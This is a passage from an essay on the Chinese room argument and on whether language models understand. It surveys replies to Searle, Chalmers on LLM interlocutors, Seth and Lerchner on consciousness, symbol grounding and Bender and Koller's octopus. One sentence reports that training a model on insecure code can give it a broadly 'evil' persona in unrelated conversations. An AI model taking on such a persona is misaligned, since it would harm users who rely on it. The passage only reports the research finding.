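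The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objected by imagining the room expanded to the size of India, with Indians doing all the processing. He found it very implausible that their work would create "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that didn't impinge on their own consciousness. It is hard to know how much weight to give this, because the example by itself mainly shows what Penrose finds hard to believe, and Cole's neurons would also find it implausible that their work produces understanding. Penrose has a separate argument, based on Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems, that computation can't account for consciousness.

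### What would do the understanding in a language model?

Language models have made it a practical question who or what the understander would be. One model may be talking to thousands of people at once, and it can be a patient tutor in one conversation and a pirate in the next. The main candidates correspond fairly well to things in the Chinese room.

| Candidate | In a language model | In the Chinese room |
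|---|---|---|
| Model | The network and its weights | The rule book |
| Physical instance | A particular piece of hardware running the model | The man |
| Virtual instance | The model at work on one conversation, on whatever hardware | The rules at work on one conversation, whoever follows them |
| Thread | One conversation, even if another model takes over | One conversation, even if someone swaps the rule book halfway through |
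| Character | The assistant, tutor or pirate who seems to be speaking | The Chinese speaker whom the people outside think they are writing to |

Chalmers discussed these candidates in a 2025 paper, "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models". A blog post by Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that he has received hundreds of emails from people who had long interactions with a language model. Chalmers doesn't assume that they were talking to a mind. He argues that the things we talk to are "quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires" (abstract of a talk on the subject, Simons Foundation, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*). Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing this. Chalmers's paper is about which thing has these quasi-beliefs. Searle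 could agree that the Chinese room has quasi-beliefs in this sense.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and because the same weights behave very differently in different contexts. He also rejects the hardware. A company may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while each machine works on many other conversations. If you were talking to the hardware, you would be talking to several interlocutors in turn, each of which would also be talking to many other people.

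A virtual instance avoids both problems, since it stays the same when the work moves to another machine. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which is still one cart even though computers around the world keep it going. Chalmers prefers threads, because a service sometimes switches models in mid-conversation and he wants to say that the user is still talking to the same thing. Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, an announcement of another of his talks, mentions a parallel with the television series *Severance*, whose office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home. Their situation is much like that of Block and Cole's two persons in one head, except that the division is by memory instead of language.

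The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that all these persisting interlocutors are an illusion. He argues that only the transcript so far and the same or similar weights connect the production of one token with the next. That is far less than what connects a person's successive thoughts.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that he has overlooked what the model carries forward internally. At each token, the model stores sets of numbers that encode what it has computed at that point, and it retrieves the relevant ones at later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which they describe as at least 20 times smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these sets, each containing 128 numbers.

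Birch could point out that a company can delete the stored numbers, recompute them from the transcript and continue the conversation unchanged. But the earlier text affects the next word only through those numbers, so they are part of the model's computation and not just another copy of the transcript. If a different model takes over, it can't use them and has to start again from the text. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer virtual instances to threads.

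That leaves the character. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot as role-playing, and they illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A language model may say it has thought of something and answer every question consistently, but if you rerun the step where it reveals the object, it may name a different one that fits the same answers. The character said it was thinking of something before any choice had been made. The example doesn't cover every present-day system, because a model that writes private notes before it replies could write down its choice.

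One can take Shanahan's view to mean that nobody is there, only a model very unlike a person and some short-lived characters. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue against Birch's claim that these characters are just projections in the user's mind. Beckmann and Butlin also take the characters seriously, because researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can give it a broadly "evil" persona that appears in unrelated conversations, which a user's imagination can't explain.

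Role play doesn't rule out understanding. An actor can play a doctor without knowing any medicine, because someone else has written the lines. A model that plays a doctor has to write its own, and if they are good medical advice, its knowledge of medicine isn't pretence in the way its memories of medical school are. Chalmers's objection to the model is therefore less serious for understanding than for belief. The same weights can play a geologist and a flat-earther, who share few beliefs, but both parts require whatever it takes to use the word "earth" properly.

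None of these writers has shown that a language model contains something that understands. But the man in Searle's room corresponds to the hardware, and most philosophers working on the problem would look for such a thing elsewhere.

### How much depends on intuition?

In 1980 Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story designed to provoke a particular reaction. He invented many such stories himself, and he advised varying the details to see whether the reaction survives. Suppose we replace the man with a machine that turns the pages and copies out the symbols. Most people would still say that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but no one inside could confirm it. They would be relying on a feeling that paper and machinery don't understand things, and strong AI was meant to challenge that feeling.

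Dennett also objected to Searle's rule of always insisting on the first-person point of view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and others saw in it a tendency towards dualism, the idea that the mind is separate from the physical world. Searle denied being a dualist, since he thought that brain processes cause consciousness and that consciousness exists in the brain. Even if we accept his rule, it doesn't specify whose point of view to take, and Searle takes the man's because it's the only one he can imagine taking.

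The Churchlands' luminous room is a warning against trusting such reactions. A man who shakes a magnet in a dark room does produce electromagnetic waves. If he shakes it three times a second, the waves are about 100,000 kilometres long, and visible light oscillates more than a hundred million million times faster. He sees nothing because his arm is slow and his eyes respond only to a narrow range of waves. Similarly, a person working through a language model by hand, at 6,000 years a token, would be more than a million million times slower than a computer running the same model, so it isn't surprising that nothing about his work looks like understanding.

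The comparison helps with the dispute over speed, in which Dennett held that intelligence has to be fast and Maudlin that thinking can be as slow as you like. The waves from the magnet are the same kind of thing as light, although nobody could read by them. If understanding is like electromagnetic radiation in general, Maudlin is right, and a very slow mind would still be a mind even if we failed to notice it. If it is like *visible* light, Dennett is right, because speed is part of what we mean by "understanding". Each seems to be right about a different thing we expect from someone who understands. A reply to "Your coat is on fire" that took 6,000 years could show a perfect grasp of the sentence, but it would come too late to help.

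The luminous room shows that a strong intuition about an unfamiliar process can be wrong, but it does not show that Searle's is. Physicists could reject the man's impression that the room was dark because they had a tested theory of electromagnetism, but nobody has a theory of understanding that is nearly as good.

Most philosophers share Searle's intuition. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, and one of their questions was whether the Chinese room understands. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these figures:

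| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Accept or lean towards "doesn't understand" | 67.12% |
| Accept or lean towards "understands" | 17.85% |
| Other | 15.13% |

These figures come from 1,031 respondents and leave out 122 who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it. About 23 per cent of the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the survey. This question was compulsory for a randomly chosen sixth of them and optional for the rest, but the compulsory group answered in almost the same proportions.

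The question was about the room, not the man, so anyone convinced by the systems reply could have answered "understands". Nearly four times as many respondents chose the opposite answer. It is less clear how believers in virtual minds would have answered, since they don't think the room itself is what understands. Respondents took the survey in October and November 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

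Few of these philosophers seem to have concluded that machines can't have minds. In the same survey, 39.19 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.83 per cent rejected or leaned against it. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, with 33.04 per cent, almost twice the share who said the room understands. Many functionalists therefore seem to think the room lacks something that another machine could have.

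## Does the argument apply to simulated brains and to neural networks?

The man in Searle's room follows rules that programmers wrote, whereas a language model learns from text. This difference alone does not show that Searle's argument applies to the AI of the 1970s but not to neural networks.

Searle wrote that "nothing that follows depends upon the details of Schank's programs", and that the same arguments would apply to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a finite list of rules. Given enough time and storage, it can do anything an ordinary computer can do. Language models run on digital chips, so Searle's claim covers them regardless of how their weights were produced.

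### A language model worked out by hand

Suppose the man gets a language model with 70 billion weights in place of Schank's program. A table converts each Chinese token into a list of numbers. He multiplies and adds these numbers using the weights, applies a few other simple functions, and ends up with a score for every possible next token. He uses the scores to pick a token, then repeats the process to pick the next one.

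At two operations per weight, a network with 70 billion weights needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token. The man in the room, doing one operation a second, would take about 4,400 years per token. An answer of ten tokens would take him 44,000 years, plus about 4,400 years for each token of the question.

Searle's narrow argument works just as well here as before. The man follows formal rules at every step and gives good answers, but he learns no Chinese. The argument also has the same weak point, since something other than the man might understand Chinese.

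But the man's ignorance is weaker evidence here than in the original room. If a Chinese speaker took his place there, she could probably see the point of many of the rules. She would notice that the story was about a restaurant and that the script filled in the meal the story left out. In the new room, the instructions fit on a few pages and would be the same if the model had been trained on Portuguese, because everything specific to Chinese is in the weights. She would understand the question, then spend thousands of years on arithmetic with no idea where it was leading. If even she can't see any understanding in the process, the man's failure to see it is weak evidence that there is none.

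The man could also carry out the training by hand, adjusting the weights after each stretch of text. This would take far longer than the age of the universe, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". So learning alone doesn't defeat the argument. Besides, someone could copy the finished weights into a second computer, which would give the same answers without having learned anything.

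### Water pipes in place of neurons

The "neurons" in a neural network only roughly resemble those in the brain. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), traces them to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed in 1943 that circuits of highly simplified neurons could perform logical operations. But a program could copy a real brain much more closely. According to the brain-simulator reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT, a computer would understand Chinese if it simulated every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. Supporters of this reply argue that if we denied this, we would also have to deny that the Chinese speaker understood the story.

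Searle found this an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, because strong AI was attractive precisely because it was supposed to explain the mind without explaining the brain. He wrote, "If we had to know how the brain worked in order to do AI ..."

Searle then replaced the man's symbols with a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When a question arrives, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" the answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If anyone suggests that the two understand it together, he replies that the man could memorise the pipes and do the firings in his imagination, and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle thinks the simulation copies the wrong thing about the brain, the pattern of firings, and leaves out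 its ability to produce understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example rests on a different intuition from the original room, where we could ask the man whether he understood Chinese. Here he only turns taps, so nobody would expect him to understand it, and Searle relies on our feeling that waterworks can't understand anything. Leibniz's visitor had the same feeling inside the mill, and would have had it inside a brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would also show that brains can't understand, because they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

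Searle can reply that we know from our own case that brains understand, while we don't know this about pipes. That is a good reason to be more confident about brains. But we can't tell from our own case whether brains understand because of their chemistry or because of their pattern of firings, which the pipes also have.

### Networks, rules and a gymnasium

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they blamed the kind of program it runs. Their paper *Could a machine think?* (1990) traced the early confidence in symbol-manipulating machines to results by Alonzo Church and Turing. These imply that if any step-by-step procedure could produce a person's behaviour, a symbol-manipulating machine could produce it too. The Churchlands thought the brain works differently, by transforming vectors, which are lists of numbers. For example, the activity levels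 of the cells in your eye form one list, and the connections to the next layer of cells turn it into another. The philosopher Andy Clark took a similar position in 1991. He granted that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but thought Searle was wrong about networks, whose structure is much finer and more flexible.

Searle answered with the Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one node in a network and passing signals to the others. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the gym as a whole to understand it. Ned Block had described something similar in 1978, with the whole population of China in place of the neurons. When a citizen's phone rings, he or she calls the numbers on a list, and the calls reproduce the pattern of firings in a brain. Block mainly wanted to know whether such a nation could be in pain while none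 of its citizens was.

Jack Copeland thought that concluding the whole doesn't understand because its parts don't was an even more glaring mistake in the gym than in the original room. The gym is the weaker example because each person in it, like each student in Dneprov's stadium, does only a tiny fraction of the work. The scale is also hard to imagine. Kurzweil estimated that simulating a brain would take a hundred trillion people, about 12,000 times as many as are alive today.

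But Searle didn't need the gym, because one man with a pencil can do the work of all the nodes in turn, as in the example of the language model worked out by hand. If the Churchlands think the right kind of network understands, they have to say whether the man's arithmetic would produce understanding too. If they say no, then something besides the computation matters, and Searle is right about the main point. Their luminous room argument suggests they should say yes, and add that the process would be far too slow for anyone to recognise the understanding.

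### A robot with a simulated brain

The combination reply, from Berkeley and Stanford, puts a simulated brain inside a robot that behaves just like a person, and treats the whole as one system. Searle admitted that we would credit this robot with thoughts until we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. After that, he would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He contrasted it with apes and dogs, which we credit with minds because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they have eyes, noses and skin much like ours.

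Progress in biology might undermine the first reason. Suppose neuroscientists could explain everything a dog does by tracing its neurons, without mentioning what it wants. Few people would conclude that the dog wants nothing. So a mechanical explanation of behaviour doesn't by itself show that there is no mind behind it. Searle would say that a formal program is a special case, but he needs the original argument to establish that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that his view should apply even to a spouse of many years who turned out to be silicon inside.

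Others at Berkeley gave what Searle called the many-mansions reply. They said that digital computers are just today's technology, and that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes understanding requires. Searle objected only that this changed "strong AI" from a precise claim about programs into a term for anything that artificially produced a mind.

### Which causal powers?

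Searle argued that brains understand and water pipes don't because brains have the right causal powers. He said he could understand English because he was an organism with a certain chemical and physical structure, which under certain conditions can produce perception, understanding and learning. He thought Martians might also understand, even if they were made of different materials. Whether they could is a question for scientists, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

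In his abstract, Searle also said, as a trivial point, that anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain. A flying machine must have enough power to get off the ground, as a bird does, but it doesn't need feathers. Similarly, a machine that understands must have whatever powers understanding requires, but it doesn't need every power the brain has.

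Critics complained that Searle never said which powers these were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there was considerable evidence that mental processes involve manipulating symbols, and he thought Searle offered no other explanation of them.

Searle left it to future research to explain what brains do that produces understanding. This gap doesn't refute his claim that a program isn't enough. People knew that stomachs digest food long before they understood the chemistry, and they could have said correctly that a drawing of a stomach digests nothing. But Searle also said that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff to understand anything, and he couldn't know that without knowing what the right kind of stuff does.

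### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a further difficulty in 1980. Suppose that surgeons gradually replaced the cells in your brain with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. On Searle's view, he wrote, you would probably keep speaking just as you do now, except that you would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Chalmers later developed a similar argument about consciousness. Applied to understanding, it goes like this:

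1. You understand English, and your brain consists of living cells.
2. Surgeons could replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron would have.
3. The rest of your brain would carry on as before, so you would say and do just what you would have done anyway.
4. The surgeons could repeat this for every neuron without changing your behaviour.
5. If you lost your understanding along the way, it would either vanish at one particular neuron or fade gradually.
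6. Neither is plausible. One neuron couldn't make all the difference, and a gradual loss would leave you insisting that you understood every word when you understood hardly any.
7. So you would still understand English at the end, because the organisation of your brain had stayed the same.

A follower of Searle could accept that you would still understand English but reject the explanation in step 7, because silicon chips might happen to have the right causal powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variation that makes this reply harder to defend. A man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one by one, and surgeons replace them with artificial ones that work by radio. When an artificial neuron receives a signal, a light goes on in the Chinese room, and Searle follows his program and flips the switches that make the neuron respond. The organisation of Otto's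 brain stays the same, but Searle does more and more of its work by following rules.

If following rules can't produce understanding, Otto must lose his, so a follower of Searle has to reject step 6. Some people who have had strokes speak fluent nonsense without noticing, so people can be badly wrong about whether they understand, and rejecting the step isn't absurd. But everyone around those people notices the nonsense, whereas Otto would go on giving sensible answers, explaining jokes and correcting other people's grammar. It's much harder to believe that he meant nothing by any of it.

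Many recent critics reject step 2 instead. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal. Because it passes freely through cell membranes, a chip would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith expects a brain with silicon parts to behave differently, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and precise timing all affect what neurons do. According to lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, he thinks that if two systems do exactly the same things, inside and out, either both are conscious or neither is. So he can avoid Pylyshyn's strange conclusion without accepting that a computer could be conscious.

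Seth also reports Block's more basic objection that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on living cells, it *would* change as they disappeared, and the person might not notice, because people don't always notice changes in their experience.

Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it supports only the claim that a faithful copy of a brain would understand. No one made a language model by copying a brain neuron by neuron, so anyone who claims that language models understand needs another argument.

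### Is the wall running a word processor?

In the Chinese room argument, Searle granted that computers have syntax. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he argued that even syntax exists only relative to an observer. A voltage is a physical fact, but it counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one. His example was the wall behind him, which has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a popular word processor at the time. In that sense the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program, including any program in the brain. If so, saying that the brain runs a program doesn't explain the mind.

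Whether the wall really runs WordStar depends on what running a program requires. The usual definition uses a mapping, *f*, from physical states to states of the program. If the program goes from state *A* to state *A′*, the object must go from a physical state *p* to another, *p′*, such that *f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p′*) = *A′*. If only one run has to match, this definition is far too easy to satisfy. You could record what the wall did for ten seconds, label its first state "user presses K", label the next "K appears on screen", and so on.

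Chalmers replied that the match must also hold for runs that never happened. If the user had pressed J instead, the wall would have had to go into the state labelled "J appears on screen", and the same applies to every other key at every point. He also required separate parts of the program's state, such as the letters in its memory, to correspond to separate parts of the object. Engineers designed laptops to meet these conditions, but the wall doesn't meet them, since nothing in it would have changed in the right way if someone had pressed J.

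This answers the example of the wall, but we can still interpret some systems as computing more than one thing. Consider a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. It computes "and" if "high" means "true", and "or" if "high" means "false", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Searle is right that nothing in the circuit determines which of the two it computes. But the voltages depend on one another in the same way whichever label we choose, and functionalists define mental states by patterns of dependence like this one.

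By 1991, Fodor had adopted a stricter definition of running a program, in which each symbol must directly cause the next step, with no man in between. By that definition, Searle in his room isn't running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of the "zillions" of criticisms he had received. He had a point, since "computer" used to be a job title, and the workers who held it were as clear an example as any of people running programs.

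### Seth and Lerchner on consciousness

Recent arguments that minds need a particular kind of matter are mostly about phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Searle held that consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain's biology, a view he called biological naturalism. Seth uses the same name for the claim that only living things, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious.

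Part of Seth's argument is that the brain has no separation between software and hardware. Engineers build that separation into computers so that a program gives the same results on any suitable machine. But some neurons, for example, seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, so their signalling is also part of how they stay alive. Timing also matters in the brain, whereas a Turing machine's result depends only on the order of its steps.

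Seth also suspects that consciousness depends on the way living things maintain themselves. He thinks that what we experience is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses concern the body and help keep things like blood pressure within the limits we need to survive. Even single cells constantly rebuild and maintain themselves, which computers don't do. Seth concludes that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present course, though he doesn't claim to have shown that a conscious machine is impossible.

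This might explain why hunger and fear feel the way they do. It's less clear why something would have to maintain itself to have any experiences at all. In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Continuous signals, for instance, also occur in analogue electronics. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and to surprising abilities in very simple systems, and concludes that we probably can't set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

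Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. Intelligence is about what a system can do, so he allows that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may be real intelligence. He remarks that computers play a version of chess "even if they lack a humanlike understanding of the game", but his argument about living bodies doesn't show that they lack it. Someone who thinks understanding doesn't require experience could accept everything Seth says about consciousness and still believe that a language model understands Chinese.

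Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, claims to prove logically that running a program can't produce consciousness. He works at Google DeepMind but says his findings don't represent its views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). His argument is close to Searle's about the wall. A transistor settles into stable voltages by itself, but someone has to decide that a whole range of voltages counts as the symbol "1". Lerchner calls whoever decides this a mapmaker, and argues that the mapmaker must already be conscious, so computation presupposes consciousness and can't produce it. He applies the argument to neural networks as well, because the numbers inside them are also symbols from a finite set. Like Searle, he allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical make-up, and he doesn't require it to be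 biological.

The weakest step is the claim that grouping voltages together requires a mapmaker. In Lerchner's example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event but makes no difference to the computation. This is because the next transistor responds in the same way to both voltages, and it would go on doing so even if no engineers were left. The circuit itself now groups the voltages, although people designed it and named its states.

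*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against philosophers who define computation by physical mechanisms alone. It argues that saying two different devices perform the same computation is already an abstraction, and that a mapmaker has to decide which devices belong together. But biologists made the same kind of decision when they grouped a trout's heart with a horse's, and both kinds of heart pumped blood before there were any biologists.

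*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), a reply to the simulation objection, concedes that neither a written description nor a film of a brain is conscious. It also accepts that a device could copy a brain's outward behaviour but lack the internal mechanism that matters. But none of these examples shows that a machine couldn't have the same internal causal organisation as a brain. Lerchner denies the paper's further claim that this organisation is what makes a system conscious. Even if that claim is true, a language model would need the right organisation to be conscious, and fluent conversation alone wouldn't show that it had it.

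Unlike Seth, Lerchner also draws a conclusion about concepts. He thinks a program that learns to group pictures of red things has only found a region in a space of numbers, and that it would need to have experienced red to have the concept. If he is right, a language model doesn't understand the word "red" when it writes about tomatoes. But people blind from birth wouldn't have the concept either, although they can explain what a red traffic light is for.

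## Can words get their meaning from text alone?

Some people agree that nobody in the Chinese room understands Chinese, and they blame the room's isolation from the world. The man inside has never matched a Chinese word to anything he can see, touch or eat. According to the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, a computer could understand Chinese if it controlled a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Children learn what "hamburger" means by seeing and eating one, and the robot might learn the word in a similar way. If supporters of this reply are right that understanding requires contact with the world, a language model that learns only from text doesn't understand its words.

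### A room inside a robot

Searle pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply has already given up strong AI, by accepting that understanding takes more than a program. He then argued that contact with the world wouldn't help, because cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese", in the words of *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025). Suppose the room is inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach the man now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but nobody tells him this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the camera's output reaches him as binary digits on a ticker tape in the corner. He has more work to do, and he still doesn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

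Kurzweil's objection about brains applies to this answer too, since eyes send the brain only electrical pulses and people still understand the word. So the man's ignorance of where his symbols come from doesn't show that the robot understands nothing.

Jerry Fodor made a related objection in 1980. He agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs. But he thought a computer with the right causal connections to the world could have beliefs about it, and that a little man in the robot's head was the wrong connection. Searle had looked at one bad connection and concluded that none would work. Fodor was right that this conclusion doesn't follow, but he couldn't say what the right connections were. It's also hard to see why replacing the man with a chip that passed on exactly the same signals would matter.

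The robot is also a better example for the virtual mind reply than Cole's nurse from Chengdu. If you ask the robot in Chinese what it sees, it may answer that it sees you. If you telephone Searle in the room and ask him in English, he will say he sees the walls of the room. The nurse could be a fictional character, but the robot's report is about a real person in front of a camera, and it is either true or false.

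### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how symbols could have a meaning of their own, instead of one that depends on the people who read them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more characters.

Harnad thought learning Chinese from the dictionary would be difficult but possible for someone who, like a codebreaker, already had a first language and knew something of the world. He thought learning it as a *first* language this way would be impossible, and this is closer to the position of a computer that has only symbols.

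A dictionary isn't useless, though, if you know some of the words in it. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) asks how many you need before the definitions can supply the rest. You start with the known words, add every word whose definition uses only those, and repeat until you can add no more. Take a dictionary with four entries:

- *mare*: female horse
- *stallion*: male horse
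- *male*: not female
- *female*: not male

If you know only "horse" and "not", you can't work out "male" or "female", because they define each other. If someone shows you what "female" means, you can work out "male", and then "mare" and "stallion". At least one word in every such loop has to get its meaning from outside the loop.

Harnad proposed grounding the basic words in perception. When you see a horse, its shape on your retina produces an internal copy, which lets you judge how alike two horses look. To call something a horse, you also need a detector for the features that separate horses from mules and giraffes, which you mostly have to learn from examples. Words for such categories can then be combined, so someone who has never seen a zebra can learn that it is a horse with stripes. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the detectors.

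He was scathing about the idea that one could write the symbolic program first and connect it to the world afterwards. He thought that learning to pick out the things words refer to was most of the problem.

Harnad criticized programs like SAM, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A language model is a neural network, but it learns about horses from text, so it may still only connect words to other words, as a dictionary does. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that text is ungrounded just as symbols are.

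### The octopus

The best-known argument that language models can't learn meaning from text comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it's excellent at noticing which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

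The octopus handles ordinary chat easily. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply with the kind of praise B used to send, but it couldn't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. When a bear later attacks A and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks, the octopus can't help her.

The argument behind the story goes roughly like this:

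1. Meaning is a relation between the form of an expression and something outside language. Bender and Koller wrote it as a set of pairs, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, in which *E* contains expressions and *I* contains communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across.
2. Text contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it alone.
4. Language models learn only from text.
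5. Therefore language models can't learn meaning.

The question about the bear was supposed to show that the octopus didn't understand the messages. When Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, an early language model, it produced nothing useful. Any good chatbot now gives sensible advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. So the story was a poor guide to what a system could learn to *say* from text. The main argument survives, since Bender and Koller can reply that the chatbot learned from far more messages than the octopus did.

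Premise 3 is the one to doubt. If you overhear one half of a phone call, you can often work out much of the other half, because each person's words depend on the other's. Similarly, people write that bats roost in attics because bats do roost in attics, so the patterns in text carry information about bats. Defenders of the premise can answer that you already know English and have used a telephone, just as Harnad's codebreakers already know a language. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the octopus could easily learn what a coconut is, but it doesn't show that nothing could learn it from enough text.

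### Meaning, reference and understanding

The octopus example raises three separate questions, which may have different answers: whether the messages the octopus sends mean anything, whether any state inside it refers to coconuts, and whether it understands what it is sending.

A photocopier can produce a copy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides. The copy is full of meaningful sentences, but nothing inside the machine refers to pesticides, and the machine understands nothing. Cells in a frog's eye respond to small dark moving things, and many philosophers would say their signals refer to flies. But the frog doesn't write sentences and presumably doesn't understand what an insect is.

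People can also say something meaningful without fully understanding it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe a woman called Sita who overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window. She doesn't know whether it is the animal or the kind used in cricket, but she passes the message on. Her report means whatever the first speaker meant, although she doesn't know what that was.

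### A word's role among other words

In a 2022 reply to Bender and Koller, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected their first premise. Piantadosi and Hill argued that much of a word's meaning comes from its role among other words and concepts, and that a language model can learn this role from text. Philosophers call this view of meaning conceptual-role semantics.

The idea that words can get their meaning from text alone works best for words like "and", which don't name anything in the world. If you accept "it's raining" and "it's cold", you can conclude "it's raining and cold", and from that you can conclude either part. Many philosophers think that using "and" in this way is all it takes to mean *and* by it.

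Language models represent the roles of words as vectors. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) traces this approach to the linguist Zellig Harris's idea that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. During training, such words get similar vectors. Each vector is like a position on a map with very many dimensions, where "mare" is near "stallion" and far from "invoice".

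Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this fails even for "and". An AND gate, a circuit that computes "and" from two voltages, follows the same pattern, but its output, which might control the lights, isn't a statement about anything. They argue that "and" means *and* only when it joins things that are true or false, and they don't think a language model's sentences are true or false.

This is a good objection to any theory on which a single pattern is enough. But talk about restaurants is hard to interpret as chess, and very few subjects would fit everything people have written about horses. The philosopher Anders Søgaard goes further and argues that the map of words has nearly the same shape as maps of what we perceive and of physical space. If he is right, words have far fewer possible interpretations than the gate does.

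But a matching shape isn't enough for reference. A street plan of one new town might fit another perfectly if the same architect designed both. It is still a plan of the first town, because that is the town the person who drew it surveyed. So it seems that a word's role can account for much of its meaning, but reference also depends on where the word came from.

### Borrowing reference from other people

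Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words can refer to things because the model learns them from text in which people used those words to talk about the world.

Their argument relies on a case like that of Lucy, who first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from an unreliable website. She reads there that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so her statement is false, but it is still about Peano. Lucy has never met Peano, wouldn't recognize him, and has only one belief about him, which is wrong. She can still refer to him because she got his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a language model could refer to Peano in the same way.

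The standard objection comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you got the name from people who used it for the emperor, but you aren't talking about him. To borrow a name's reference, you have to intend to use it as they did. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that having this intention can't require much, since few speakers could describe it. They admit they have no clear argument that language models can have such an intention, but they see none against it either.

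Their account is more convincing about what words refer to than about understanding. Lucy can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a language model that could do no more than that would hardly satisfy anyone who hoped it understood mathematics.

### What could make a vector refer to something?

The account of borrowed reference is about words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether the vectors inside a model can refer to things in the world. They build on theories that philosophers developed for brains and animals, which usually set two conditions:

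- The state carries information about something, so that it varies with the thing it is about.
- The state has the job of carrying that information, because some process such as evolution or learning kept it for doing so.

Tree rings meet the first condition, since they vary with the age of the tree, but they fail the second because trees didn't evolve them as a record. The frog's cells meet both, because frogs whose cells responded to flies caught more of them.

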